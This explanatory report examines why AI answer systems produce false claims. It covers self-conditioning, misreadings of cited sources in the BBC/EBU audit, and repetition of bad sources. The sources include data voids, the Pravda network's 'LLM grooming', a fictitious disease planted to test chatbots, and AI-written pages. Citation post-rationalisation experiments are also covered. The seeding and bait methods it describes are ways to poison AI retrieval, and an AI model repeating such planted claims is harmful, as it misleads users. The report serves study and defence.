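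### Answers that build on their own sentences

A model writes each word using all the text before it, including what it has already written. Once it has written that the bridge opened in 1983, it may then describe the ceremony that year. Dassen and colleagues warn that the signals that tie a claim to its source may also fade as the model writes a long report.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this dependence inside models in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from an output word and works backwards through the network, dividing credit for that word among the earlier ones. The total credit stays the same at every layer. They then combined the credit for words that carry meaning, such as nouns, verbs and names, to estimate how much each fragment of the answer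 depended on each passage in the sources and on each earlier fragment.

Invented fragments depended more on the model's own earlier text and less on the sources. Hu and colleagues think the model was treating content like linking text, the words that join one statement to the next and naturally depend on what came just before. To check their credit scores, they removed and restored fragments for 100 samples, and the fragments with the highest scores had the largest effect on the output. That supports the scores, but it doesn't prove that depending on earlier text causes inventions, because a sound concluding sentence also depends on the sentences before it.

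To detect hallucinations, a small language model checks each fragment of the answer against the text that received the most credit for it, and flags the response if too many fragments look unsupported. On RAGTruth this gave an F1 score of 76.6 percent for Llama 7B and 81.8 percent for Llama 13B. Flagging every response would have scored about 68 percent for the 7B model, so the gain for that model is moderate. The task shortcut that undermined ReDeEP probably doesn't explain the gain, because the sample had hallucinations in 510 of 989 responses, exactly the rate that Dubanowska and colleagues give for question answering alone. But Hu and colleagues trained the detector separately for each dataset, so these results don't show how well it would work on unfamiliar material.

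All these methods require access to the model's internals. Outside auditors of a commercial product have to rely on cruder signs, such as whether the answer changes when they repeat the question.

### True additions and hidden sources

Critics of this view can reply that many unsupported claims are true, or come from material that the system used but didn't show. There is good evidence that unsupported answers can be right. On the larger datasets, the leading models in Joren and colleagues' study answered 35 to 62 percent of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. The researchers think memory explains most of this. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess had a fair chance of being right, and in other cases the context supplied one missing fact and the model had the rest in memory.

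Auditors of real products, including Google's AI Overviews, see only the cited pages, so they can't tell whether an unsupported claim came from hidden material. A high rate of unsupported claims in such an audit is therefore weak evidence that the model invented them.

The reply works less well against controlled experiments. Joren and colleagues supplied the context themselves, so there were no hidden pages. They also compared the answers with known ones, so true additions counted as correct. Of the 52 questions with insufficient context, GPT-4o answered 20 and got 12 right, while Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 26 and got 5 right. Models evidently differ a great deal in how often their unsupported answers are true.

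Even some of these wrong answers may be misreadings rather than inventions, because the researchers made the test difficult by including closely related information in the contexts, often with names from the question.

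## The view that the model misreads what its sources say

A model can easily mix up the facts on a page when many of them are closely related. In 2025 a journalist asked Google's Gemini how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs. Gemini answered that the tariffs on Canada and Mexico were on "certain goods, including fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited presented them as punishment for the two countries' failure to act on fentanyl trafficking. The page was a sensible one to consult, and a reader who glanced at it would find Canada, Mexico, tariffs and fentanyl all mentioned.

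The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, collected this example and hundreds of others for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). These examples are the best evidence for the view that most of the harm comes from answers that distort a sound source, rather than from invented claims or copied errors. The argument is that models are most likely to invent claims when the documents lack the answer, and can copy an error only from a source that contains one. For many ordinary questions, good pages exist and the system finds them, so the remaining errors are misreadings. These are harder to catch than a made-up date because most of the sentence is correct.

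Misread claims also appear under the names of reputable sources. ChatGPT cited the BBC for the claim that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after the exoneration of Peter Sullivan, who had spent more than 38 years in prison. According to the BBC's page, the new investigation began while his appeal was still underway. The BBC journalist who reviewed the answer called it "materially unfair to Merseyside Police". Such errors can also reduce trust in the broadcaster, since 42 percent of British adults told BBC researchers that they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors.

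These studies don't prove that misreadings do the most harm, because they measured only how often answers go wrong and in what ways.

### Kinds of misreading

The simplest kind of misreading mixes up two people or organisations. Heise's *AI and Hallucinations* describes a chatbot that called a court reporter a murderer after wrongly matching names and articles, presumably because he had written about murder trials. Heise attributes the error to associations inside the model, so the articles may not have been in the retrieved context. In a clearer case from the EBU study, ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling the Ukraine minerals deal "balanced and fair", although the page it cited correctly attributed the words to Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economic affairs minister. The same thing happens to companies, as in the Munich case discussed later.

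AI assistants can present old news as current. Microsoft's Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was underway in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. This is close to faithful repetition, but the answer turned a claim about 2006 into one about 2025. Outdated answers don't always come from old pages. In late May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, about five weeks after his death. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), the cited source had the right pope, so the wrong one may well have come from the model's memory. Copilot called Francis the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer.

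A model can present a reported opinion as fact by leaving out whose opinion it is. Copilot's answer to Czech Radio included the claim that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history", but didn't attribute it to Alexandr Vondra, the politician who expressed that opinion in the interview Copilot used as its source.

Dropping a qualification can change what a number means. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or about 11 percent. According to its source, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29. Climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86 percent. AI answers can also leave out uncertainty. After the 2025 Myanmar earthquake, the US Geological Survey's model gave a 35 percent probability of between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. Gemini reported that the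 Survey had estimated the toll "could exceed 10,000", without saying how likely that was.

A model can mistake satire for fact because the wording alone may not show that a text is satirical. When Radio France asked Perplexity why people hate Tesla, Perplexity based part of its answer on a satirical column and stated as fact that arriving in a Tesla at a left-wing family dinner could provoke hostile reactions.

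A model can also combine two facts into a claim that neither source makes. Elon Musk faced accusations of making a Nazi salute, and he later resigned as an adviser to Trump. Copilot implied that the accusations caused his resignation. The EBU found no evidence of this, and the page Copilot cited was a photo gallery that didn't specifically address the question.

Several of these errors could pass a check that only compares an answer's wording with the page's, because the interview does contain the claim about NATO and the column does mention the dinner. The share of claims that cited pages contradict, discussed later with the audits, therefore leaves out some misreadings.

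### What the BBC and EBU counted

The study involved 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches ("Who is the Pope?" was one), and each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own content where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI assistants from their sites lifted the block for the test. Then 271 journalists reviewed 2,709 answers to these questions, along with a few hundred answers to local questions, without being told which assistant had written each one. They rated accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising (adding a slant that the source lacks). An issue was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

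| Share of answers | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 45% | At least one significant issue of any kind |
| 31% | A significant sourcing issue: the cited page lacks the claim, the answer has no direct links, or it makes a false or uncheckable statement about where its information came from |
| 20% | A significant inaccuracy, in the facts or in a direct quotation |

None of these figures measures how often models misread their sources. The 45 percent includes answers with correct facts but missing links, and it would be about 34 percent without Gemini. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72 percent of its answers, compared with 15 to 24 percent for the others, and 42 percent of its answers had no direct links. The rate of accuracy problems hardly differed between the four, at 18 to 22 percent, but this figure combines different causes. In its press release, the EBU (2025) described these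 problems as "including hallucinated details and outdated information".

The counts in the report's appendix come closer to measuring misreading. Leaving quotations aside, reviewers found significant inaccuracies in 464 answers. They judged that 288 of these, or 62 percent, cited the reviewers' own organisation as a source but reproduced its content inaccurately. This is probably the best single number for the misreading view, but it is rough. Some of the 288 may be cases where the assistant invented a claim and attributed it to a broadcaster. The request to use the broadcaster's content must have raised the count, which also excludes distortions of other publishers' pages.

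The judges also had a stake in the result, because broadcasters compete with these products for audiences and CBC/Radio-Canada was among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names prevents favouritism between them but not a dislike of them all. The project teams rechecked every significant issue reviewers flagged, which would catch false alarms more reliably than missed errors. The report gives no figure for agreement between reviewers. Rates of significant inaccuracy ranged from 8 to 40 percent across broadcasters, and the EBU accepts that reviewers interpreting the rating scale differently probably explains some of the variation.

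The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier, and its own results improved. The share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51 to 37 percent, the share with significant inaccuracies from 31 to 25 percent, and the share that confused opinion with fact from 12 to 3 percent. Newsrooms can drop qualifications too. Heise reported the fall from 51 to 37 percent as a fall in "incorrect answers" and didn't mention that it came from the BBC's data alone.

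Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a report on an EBU event in Geneva in July 2026, repeated the EBU's 2025 figures of 45 and 31 percent. It also included a Reuters Institute finding that 10 percent of survey respondents now used chatbots for news. By then the answers behind the EBU's figures were more than a year old, and ChatGPT's answers had come from GPT-4o, which is now several generations behind.

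### Overconfidence about documents

*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025), a much smaller study, isolates the reading step better. It tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM on up to 300 documents about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States, nearly all of them news articles and legal papers. The tools didn't search the web, so bad web results can't explain the errors, though ChatGPT and NotebookLM still had to pick passages from the files. The five questions ranged from the main arguments for a ban to a request for specific testimony, with page numbers, from one Supreme Court case.

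One of the researchers checked the 40 answers sentence by sentence and found errors in 12. The error rate was 40 percent each for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13 percent for NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites sources in its responses. NotebookLM made errors in 2 of only 15 answers, so the gap could partly be luck.

Hagar and colleagues conclude that models "invent interpretations" rather than facts. Most of the errors were claims that went further than the documents did, and few were invented names or numbers. The tools presented attributed views as plain statements, such as a senator's opinion at a hearing about TikTok's dangers, which they reported as uncontested fact. They also described documents in ways the text didn't support, such as "written for a general audience".

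Only the first of these habits is clearly misreading. A remark about a document's audience doesn't distort the document, and may well be true, since newspapers do write for a general audience. The conclusion is also a little too strong. The researchers found several fabricated quotations and an answer in which ChatGPT presented a possible TikTok ban as a response to Chinese policy, a claim that isn't in the source it cited.

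### Fewer hedges

A tool that drops attributions such as "the senator thinks" may also drop hedges such as "perhaps". In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini 11,000 real Google queries, with and without web search, and collected Google's AI Overviews for the same queries. They then measured the share of tentative words, such as "maybe", and certainty words, such as "always", in each answer.

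| System | Tentative words (%) | Certainty words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini without search | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini with search | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Adding search to GPT-4o-mini cut tentative words by 40 percent. The paper's headline figure, a reduction in hedging of up to 60 percent, comes from comparing GPT-4o-mini without search to AI Overviews, which use a different model and appeared for only 58 percent of the queries. The abstract also describes confidence language as preserved, although certainty words fell by 30 and 50 percent, less than the hedges did.

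The bigger limitation for studying misreading is that these counts cover only words in the answers, so they don't show whether an answer dropped a hedge that was in its source. A model can rightly drop a "maybe" about a date after looking it up. Huang and colleagues think the answers are more assertive than their sources warrant. That may be right, but testing it would require comparing hedged sentences in the sources with the answer sentences based on them.

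For more direct evidence of which sources get used, they split a sample of answers into single facts and used an entailment model to estimate how many of those facts each cited page supported. Pages with more certainty words, or more causal words such as "because", supported more of the answer. In AI Overviews, the share of facts supported by pages with a negative tone was about 14 percentage points below the average for their answer. Nobody checked the entailment model's estimates by hand for this study. If the pattern is real, every sentence in an overview could be faithful to its sources while the whole leaves a more positive impression than they do.

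### Misread or invented?

Copilot's claim about Musk's resignation is hard to classify. It looks like a misreading because it distorts real events that the press had reported. But no source is known to have made the causal link, so it also fits the definition of a confabulation. Splitting it into atomic claims makes it even harder to classify, because the claims about the resignation and the accusations are both true, while the claim that one led to the other looks purely invented.

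Annotation schemes differ on this. Under Maynez and colleagues' rule for intrinsic hallucinations, a wrong combination of details from the source is a misreading. Under Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's five labels, the Musk claim would probably be Omitted, which is closer to invention, because the cited page doesn't address the link. The EBU toolkit has separate headings for "fabricated facts" and "lack of fidelity to sources", but it lists the Musk claim under a third heading, for false causal claims. Hagar and colleagues used an existing taxonomy, and almost all the errors they found fell into its "miscellaneous" category.

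The EBU's two documents even classify one error differently. ChatGPT claimed that a journalist at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, had written about Viktor Orbán weakening the independence of Hungary's judges, but the cited article doesn't discuss this. The report gives this as an example of misrepresenting a source, while the toolkit gives it as an example of a claim without a source.

Misreading is easiest to tell from invention in quotations, because a checker can look for the original. In an answer about a strike by Birmingham's bin collectors, Perplexity quoted a union leader as complaining of "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". Her words were "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation", so Perplexity had altered a real quotation. The BBC's reviewer couldn't find two other quotations from the same answer anywhere. But the cause of a misquotation can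 still be unclear. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau as calling Trump's measures a "stupid trade war", when he had said "It's a very stupid thing to do". Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, so ChatGPT may have garbled Trudeau's words or put quotation marks around a journalist's paraphrase.

Neither study shows how often two people would agree on whether an error is an invention or a misreading, since Hagar and colleagues had a single annotator and the EBU published no agreement figure. Liu and colleagues measured agreement only on whether a source supports a claim. Agreement on how an unsupported claim came about is probably lower, because deciding that also requires a guess at what the model did. Maynez and colleagues' rule is at least easy to apply, but an auditor who counted wrong combinations as inventions would report more inventions from the same answers.

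## The view that the system repeats what bad sources say

A model that reads its documents perfectly will still repeat any errors they contain, such as page A's wrong opening year for the bridge. As models get better at keeping to their documents, faulty documents should therefore account for a growing share of the remaining errors.

The argument is strongest for data voids, which are subjects with so little reliable material that searches return poor sources. Researchers first described data voids in ordinary search engines, where users see a list of results and may notice that they all look dubious. An answer system turns the same results into a tidy paragraph, which can make their poor quality harder to notice. Good pages can also be missing because their owners block crawlers. *Synthetic Sources* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites research showing that reputable news sites block AI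 crawlers more often than sites with misinformation do.

### Rocks, glue and Google's explanation

In May 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. Users soon shared screenshots of overviews that recommended eating rocks and using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google's blog post about these answers, *AI Overviews*, lists three usual causes of errors, of which only the last is clearly a problem with the sources: the system misinterprets the question, it misinterprets a nuance of language on the web, or there isn't much good information available.

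Google's example of a data void is the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had searched for it, and few web pages dealt with it seriously. But a company that makes geological software had republished a satirical article on the subject on its website. The overview linked to that page and, according to The Decoder, recommended eating "at least one a day".

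A data void doesn't explain the advice to put glue on pizza. Google attributes that advice to sarcastic or trolling posts on discussion forums, and The Decoder names Reddit as one such source. The source was bad, but the system used a joke even though the web has plenty of serious advice about pizza and better pages were available to it.

It is also debatable whether either answer faithfully repeated its source. Someone who got the joke wouldn't agree that, according to the article, people should eat rocks. By Rashkin and colleagues' test of support, both answers are misreadings, like Perplexity's use of a satirical column about Tesla. Bad sources are therefore only part of what went wrong in the two best-known examples of a system misled by its sources.

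MSPoweruser's *Google said some of those silly AI Overview results are fake* mentions another error from the same weeks, an overview that identified Barack Obama as a Muslim. Reliable pages about Obama's religion are easy to find, so a data void is an unlikely cause. Google doesn't discuss this overview in its post, but admits that a small number of overviews misinterpreted the language on web pages.

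Google could see which pages its system had retrieved, so its diagnosis deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But it also had an interest in blaming odd questions and the state of the web, and it didn't publish a count of errors by cause. In the post, Google reported policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with overviews, but that figure covers harmful or obscene content, not ordinary mistakes.

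### The Pravda network

Unlike the satirist, some people do try to fool search engines. Since 2022, a Moscow-based group of about 150 websites called the Pravda network has republished claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit cited in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*. The nonprofit called the suspected strategy "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with claims so that large language models (LLMs) pick them up.

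NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested whether chatbots repeated the Moscow-based network's claims. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated them 33 percent of the time, and blamed deliberate seeding. infoDOCKET's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) breaks down the results for the 15 false narratives tested: the chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55 percent of answers, debunked it in 48.22 percent and gave no answer in 18.22 percent.

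According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, the audits behind the 33 percent use innocent questions, leading questions that assume a false claim is true, and requests from someone who wants to spread it. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often ordinary users meet these claims. NewsGuard defends the mixture by saying that real users include all three kinds of people. That's fair, but writing propaganda on request is a different fault from misinforming someone who asked an honest question.

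The count may also include answers that warned the reader. A similar NewsGuard audit from 2024 had a headline figure of 31.75 percent. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda* breaks this down into 152 answers with explicit disinformation and 29 that repeated the claim with a disclaimer, out of 570. Without those 29, the figure would have been about 27 percent.

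As evidence of intent, NewsGuard quoted John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive turned Moscow-based propagandist. He told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". This shows what the propagandists hope to achieve, but they may achieve less. The network copies its claims from other outlets, so a chatbot that repeats one may have found it elsewhere.

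### Data voids or grooming

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested whether chatbots cite bad pages because of grooming or, more simply, because there are no good ones. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts, and for counting claims even when chatbots had flagged them as disinformation.

On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three covered well-known Russian claims that the mainstream press had debunked, and five were close matches for stories found only on Pravda sites. *Full list of prompts and an example of a request* (2025), an appendix to the study, shows that each question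 asked for a "yes" or "no", an explanation, and links to sources.

Only 21 answers, or 5 percent, supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers linked to a Pravda site, and only four of those used the link to support the claim. The other 30 rejected the claim, but often weakly. Ten presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one identified it as an outlet known for disinformation.

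If grooming worked, the researchers reasoned, Pravda links would turn up for all kinds of questions. Instead, none of the answers about well-known claims had one. Their appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025) shows where all 34 came from:

| Question about | Chatbot | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|
| A Ukrainian defence official stealing $46 million | Copilot | 8 of 8 |
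| US laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia | Copilot | 8 of 8 |
| NATO facilities and mercenaries in Odesa | Copilot | 8 of 8 |
| Azov fighters burning an effigy of Trump | Grok-2 | 6 of 8 |
| The Pentagon supervising 13 such laboratories in Armenia | Copilot | 4 of 8 |

The best evidence for data voids comes from two questions that differed only in the country they named. Copilot never linked to Pravda when the researchers asked whether US laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine, a claim that journalists have often debunked, but it did so every time they asked the same about Armenia.

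But the 34 links come from only five combinations of question and chatbot, and repeating a question eight times doesn't produce eight independent pieces of evidence. Obscurity alone wasn't enough to produce Pravda links either, since none of the four chatbots gave one for another question that matched a Pravda story about a missile killing NATO generals in Sumy. Copilot's search or choice of sources evidently mattered as well as the shortage of good pages.

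### Whether the false answers came from bad pages

The researchers' evidence about links is better than their evidence about false answers. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, 17 had no Pravda link. Gemini's published rate of 13.5 percent implies that it gave 14 of the 21, and it never linked to Pravda. So the findings about where Pravda links appear come mostly from Copilot, and the findings about false answers come mostly from Gemini. The researchers recorded only links to Pravda, so the 17 answers might have repeated some other bad page. The models might also have learned the claims in training or guessed "yes".

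Alyukov and colleagues accept that they can't rule out hallucination, but give two reasons to doubt it. One is that they found no fabricated links, which language models often produce when asked for information that doesn't exist. This is weak evidence when a chatbot is connected to a search engine, because the search supplies real links and the chatbot can still attach them to invented claims.

Their other reason is that several chatbots supported the same false claims, which they would be unlikely to do if each were inventing its answer. That would be true of an open question, but here the question contained the falsehood and asked for a yes or no, so two chatbots that both guessed "yes" would endorse the same claim without sharing a source. They may also have learned it from the same training data. Gemini's behaviour looks somewhat more like guessing, because its verdicts on the same question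 differed 17 percent of the time on average, compared with 3 to 4 percent for the other chatbots, though changing search results could have caused some of that variation.

Data voids and hallucination don't really conflict as explanations for wrong answers. Joren and colleagues found that models gave more wrong answers when the documents lacked the information needed to answer. A data void leaves a model without that information, and the model may then copy the bad page it has or make something up.

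### NewsGuard's reply and later audits

NewsGuard agrees that data voids matter. In *AI and Data Voids*, published four months before the study by Alyukov and colleagues, Sadeghi (2025) reported that chatbots handled well-covered events reliably but had trouble with obscure subjects. Every chatbot NewsGuard asked about the massacre in Bucha identified it as a Russian atrocity, except the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which gave China's official position. Sadeghi argued that propagandists deliberately fill the gaps in coverage of obscure subjects.

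Her best example is Jepp Hansen, an invented Danish F-16 instructor. After a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media claimed that he had died there. Little else on the web mentioned anyone of that name, so a search would mainly find the false story. Chatbots from Meta and You.com repeated it as fact.

This is both a data void and deliberate disinformation, so the choice between the two explanations looks artificial. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids, but doubt that the Pravda network does so, since it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the subject. That is a reason to doubt that the network targets particular gaps, but it publishes so much that it could still fill many of them by accident.

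NewsGuard generally attributes failed replications to timing, because it tests claims in the month they are spreading, and by the time someone else repeats the test, chatbots can find articles debunking them. This may explain part of the difference between 33 and 5 percent, since Alyukov and colleagues asked their questions almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report. They also tested fewer chatbots and avoided leading questions. Neither figure disproves the other, and the lower one is probably closer to what a person asking a neutral question would have encountered that spring.

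Blocking the Pravda network doesn't necessarily stop chatbots from repeating the claims. In NewsGuard's audit of May 2025, some chatbots no longer cited Pravda sites but still repeated Russian falsehoods and cited other propaganda outlets instead. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a product for filtering such claims and sources, but that doesn't make the finding wrong.

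The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British think tank, ran a larger audit of the sources chatbots cite, out of concern that hostile states may be targeting data voids (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). The researchers put 300 prompts about the war in Ukraine, in five languages, to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek (The Insider, *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*). Nearly one in five answers referred to Russian state-controlled outlets. The share was highest for questions about Ukraine's military recruitment, at 40 percent for Grok and over 28 percent for ChatGPT (Desmarais, 2025, *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds*).

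The headline overstates the finding, because a chatbot can cite a state outlet to report Russia's claims or to reject them, as Copilot and Grok mostly did with Pravda. Citation counts show that poor sources appear in answers, but someone has to read the answers to find out how the chatbot used them.

More recent results are better for chatbots. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, using false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. AI summaries above search results did worse. This may be because they rely more heavily on the top results, as Google says its overviews are designed to do.

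### An invented disease

Nobody can be sure which page led to an answer about Ukraine, because the same claims appear on many sites. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, avoided this problem by inventing a disease. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, she and her team wrote two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online without peer review) about "bixonimania", an eye condition supposedly linked to computer screens.

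In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania, a made-up disease, "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini attributed it to "excessive exposure to blue light". ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might match it. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and the planted pages were the only possible sources for those answers. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI*, Osmanovic Thunström said that when she described only symptoms, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions, and reached bixonimania after ruling those out.

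A human reader would have noticed something wrong, because the lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the papers thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the methods section includes the sentence "This entire paper is made up". Yet the abstract of the second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), presents the disease as "a recently identified dermatological condition" and describes a trial with 50 participants. Calling the disease real therefore counts as repeating a bad source if the system kept only the abstract, and as misreading the source if it had the whole paper.

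Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) then cited one of the fake papers in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. Their discussion called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition. The journal *Cureus* published the study in November 2024 and retracted it in March 2026, after *Nature* made enquiries. The retraction notice, as quoted by Futurism, mentions "three irrelevant references", one of them to a fictitious disease. In April 2026 the preprint server withdrew the second preprint, by "Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep", almost two years after posting it.

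For 16 months, a system that used only peer-reviewed journals could still have found bixonimania in one. Osmanovic Thunström believes the journal paper made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible, but she gave no measurements in the interview. Her single planted case also can't show how often answer systems rely on retracted papers.

### Training or live search

An AI system can repeat a false claim from a web page either because the model learned the claim in training or because the system found the page in a live search. A search engine can drop a bad page quickly, but a model keeps what it has learned until its developer retrains or replaces it. People can also easily mistake a falsehood learned in training for one the model invented, because none of the retrieved pages contains it.

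Osmanovic Thunström designed her experiment to show students how a claim travels into a chatbot from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that developers use to train models. The dates suggest that the early answers came from live search rather than training. The chatbots were already describing the disease in April 2024, within weeks of the first blog post in mid-March, and developers usually stop collecting training text months before they release a model. The blog posts may even have been enough to produce these answers on their own, since the first preprint appeared only on 26 April and the second on 6 May.

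By 2026, training could also have contributed. But Futurism reports that ChatGPT told *Nature* the condition was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", and a few days later said it was real. Such a quick reversal points to different search results or ordinary randomness rather than new training.

The evidence on Russian disinformation also suggests that the false claims come from live search. The links to Pravda pages show that searches found them, and the story about Jepp Hansen was probably too new for most models to have learned in training. There are signs that models could also pick up such claims in training. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* documents Wikipedia contributors citing Pravda sites, and developers routinely train models on Wikipedia. The developers of one new model, described in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), removed the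 network's sites from their training data, which was a sensible precaution but doesn't show that other models have absorbed the claims. A direct test would be to put the same questions to the same model with search on and off. Alyukov and colleagues instead used the ordinary web versions, because they wanted the answers ordinary users would get.

### Pages written by AI

Pages written by language models are a growing source of possible errors, even when nobody is spreading propaganda. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers obtained the text of 19,154 of them and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing. Pangram classified about 16 percent of these pages as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated.

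AI-generated pages made up 27.8 percent of Copilot's sources, 14.7 percent of Gemini's, 9.4 percent of Perplexity's and 7.3 percent of ChatGPT's. About 97 percent of these pages came from websites outside the 25 that the systems cited most.

The 16 percent is probably too low for the pages that the detector, Pangram, examined. Pangram missed 31 percent of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-written, but it didn't mislabel any of 200 texts by human authors as AI-written. The share could be different among the pages the researchers couldn't read, which included PDFs and images.

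Allaham and Diakopoulos didn't check whether the pages were accurate, and an AI-written page about vitamins may be correct. The risk is that the page contains a claim that a model invented, which an answer system then repeats accurately with a link. Something similar has already happened with propaganda. In NewsGuard's 2024 audit, chatbots repeated false stories from the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post", which looked like local newspapers but were Russian fronts that used AI to produce their articles. Sadeghi adds that Russian and Chinese state media have since cited chatbots' answers to support their own claims, which creates more pages that can turn up in later searches.

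## How to trace a wrong claim to its cause

Suppose an answer wrongly says a bridge opened in 1987 and cites page A, which has the same error. The model may have repeated the page, or it may have learned the wrong year in training and cited page A because it gave the same year. An answer relies on a source only if it would have been different had the source been absent or said something else. Correcting page A should therefore correct the answer if the answer relied on it, but might make no difference if the year came from training.

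*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model can write identical text from a document or from memory, so reading page A can't show which one it used. To find out, somebody has to change what the model is given and see whether the answer changes.

### Citations added after the fact

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. Most papers use "faithful" for the first property, so "reliance" is a clearer name for the second. Suppose a model knows from training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. If it cites a document that says so, the citation is correct even though the model didn't need the document. It might also cite a document about Berlin's nightlife just because the word "Berlin" appears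 in it. Wallat and colleagues call both cases post-rationalisation.

They looked for it in Command R+, a model that Cohere built to answer questions from documents. The model answered each question from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short statement that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked again. A few stray words are a poor reason to cite a passage, but among the answers that repeated the statement, the model cited the altered passage 12 percent of the time when the passage was random, 57 percent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 percent when the model had already cited it for something else.

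The abstract's claim that up to 57 percent of citations lack faithfulness is too strong. The 57 percent is how often planted bait was cited, and the original answers were produced without bait. Command R+ can also cite several passages for one statement, so it may have kept the right citation and added a wrong one.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, and allowed one citation per sentence. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When the researchers pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still there.

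The citation moved to the altered passage for 14 to 15 percent of claims on two sets of questions about Wikipedia passages, 9 percent on a third Wikipedia set, and 3 percent on a set of web passages. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better.

Khan and Bhuyan also ran the same passages without the planted words as a control. This makes a large difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Counting any citation of the passage, the model cited all of these passages before the planting and 79 to 90 percent of them afterward, so the high rate afterward is not evidence that the planted words caused the citations.

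The controlled experiment is good evidence that citations can follow matching words, but weaker evidence that the answers came from memory. Once the words are in the cartoon summary, a model that cites it could be following the instruction to answer from the passages, and Khan and Bhuyan didn't check by hand how often this happened. The model may also have read the answer in the Ledger article and cited the wrong passage.

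### Removing a source or changing a fact in it

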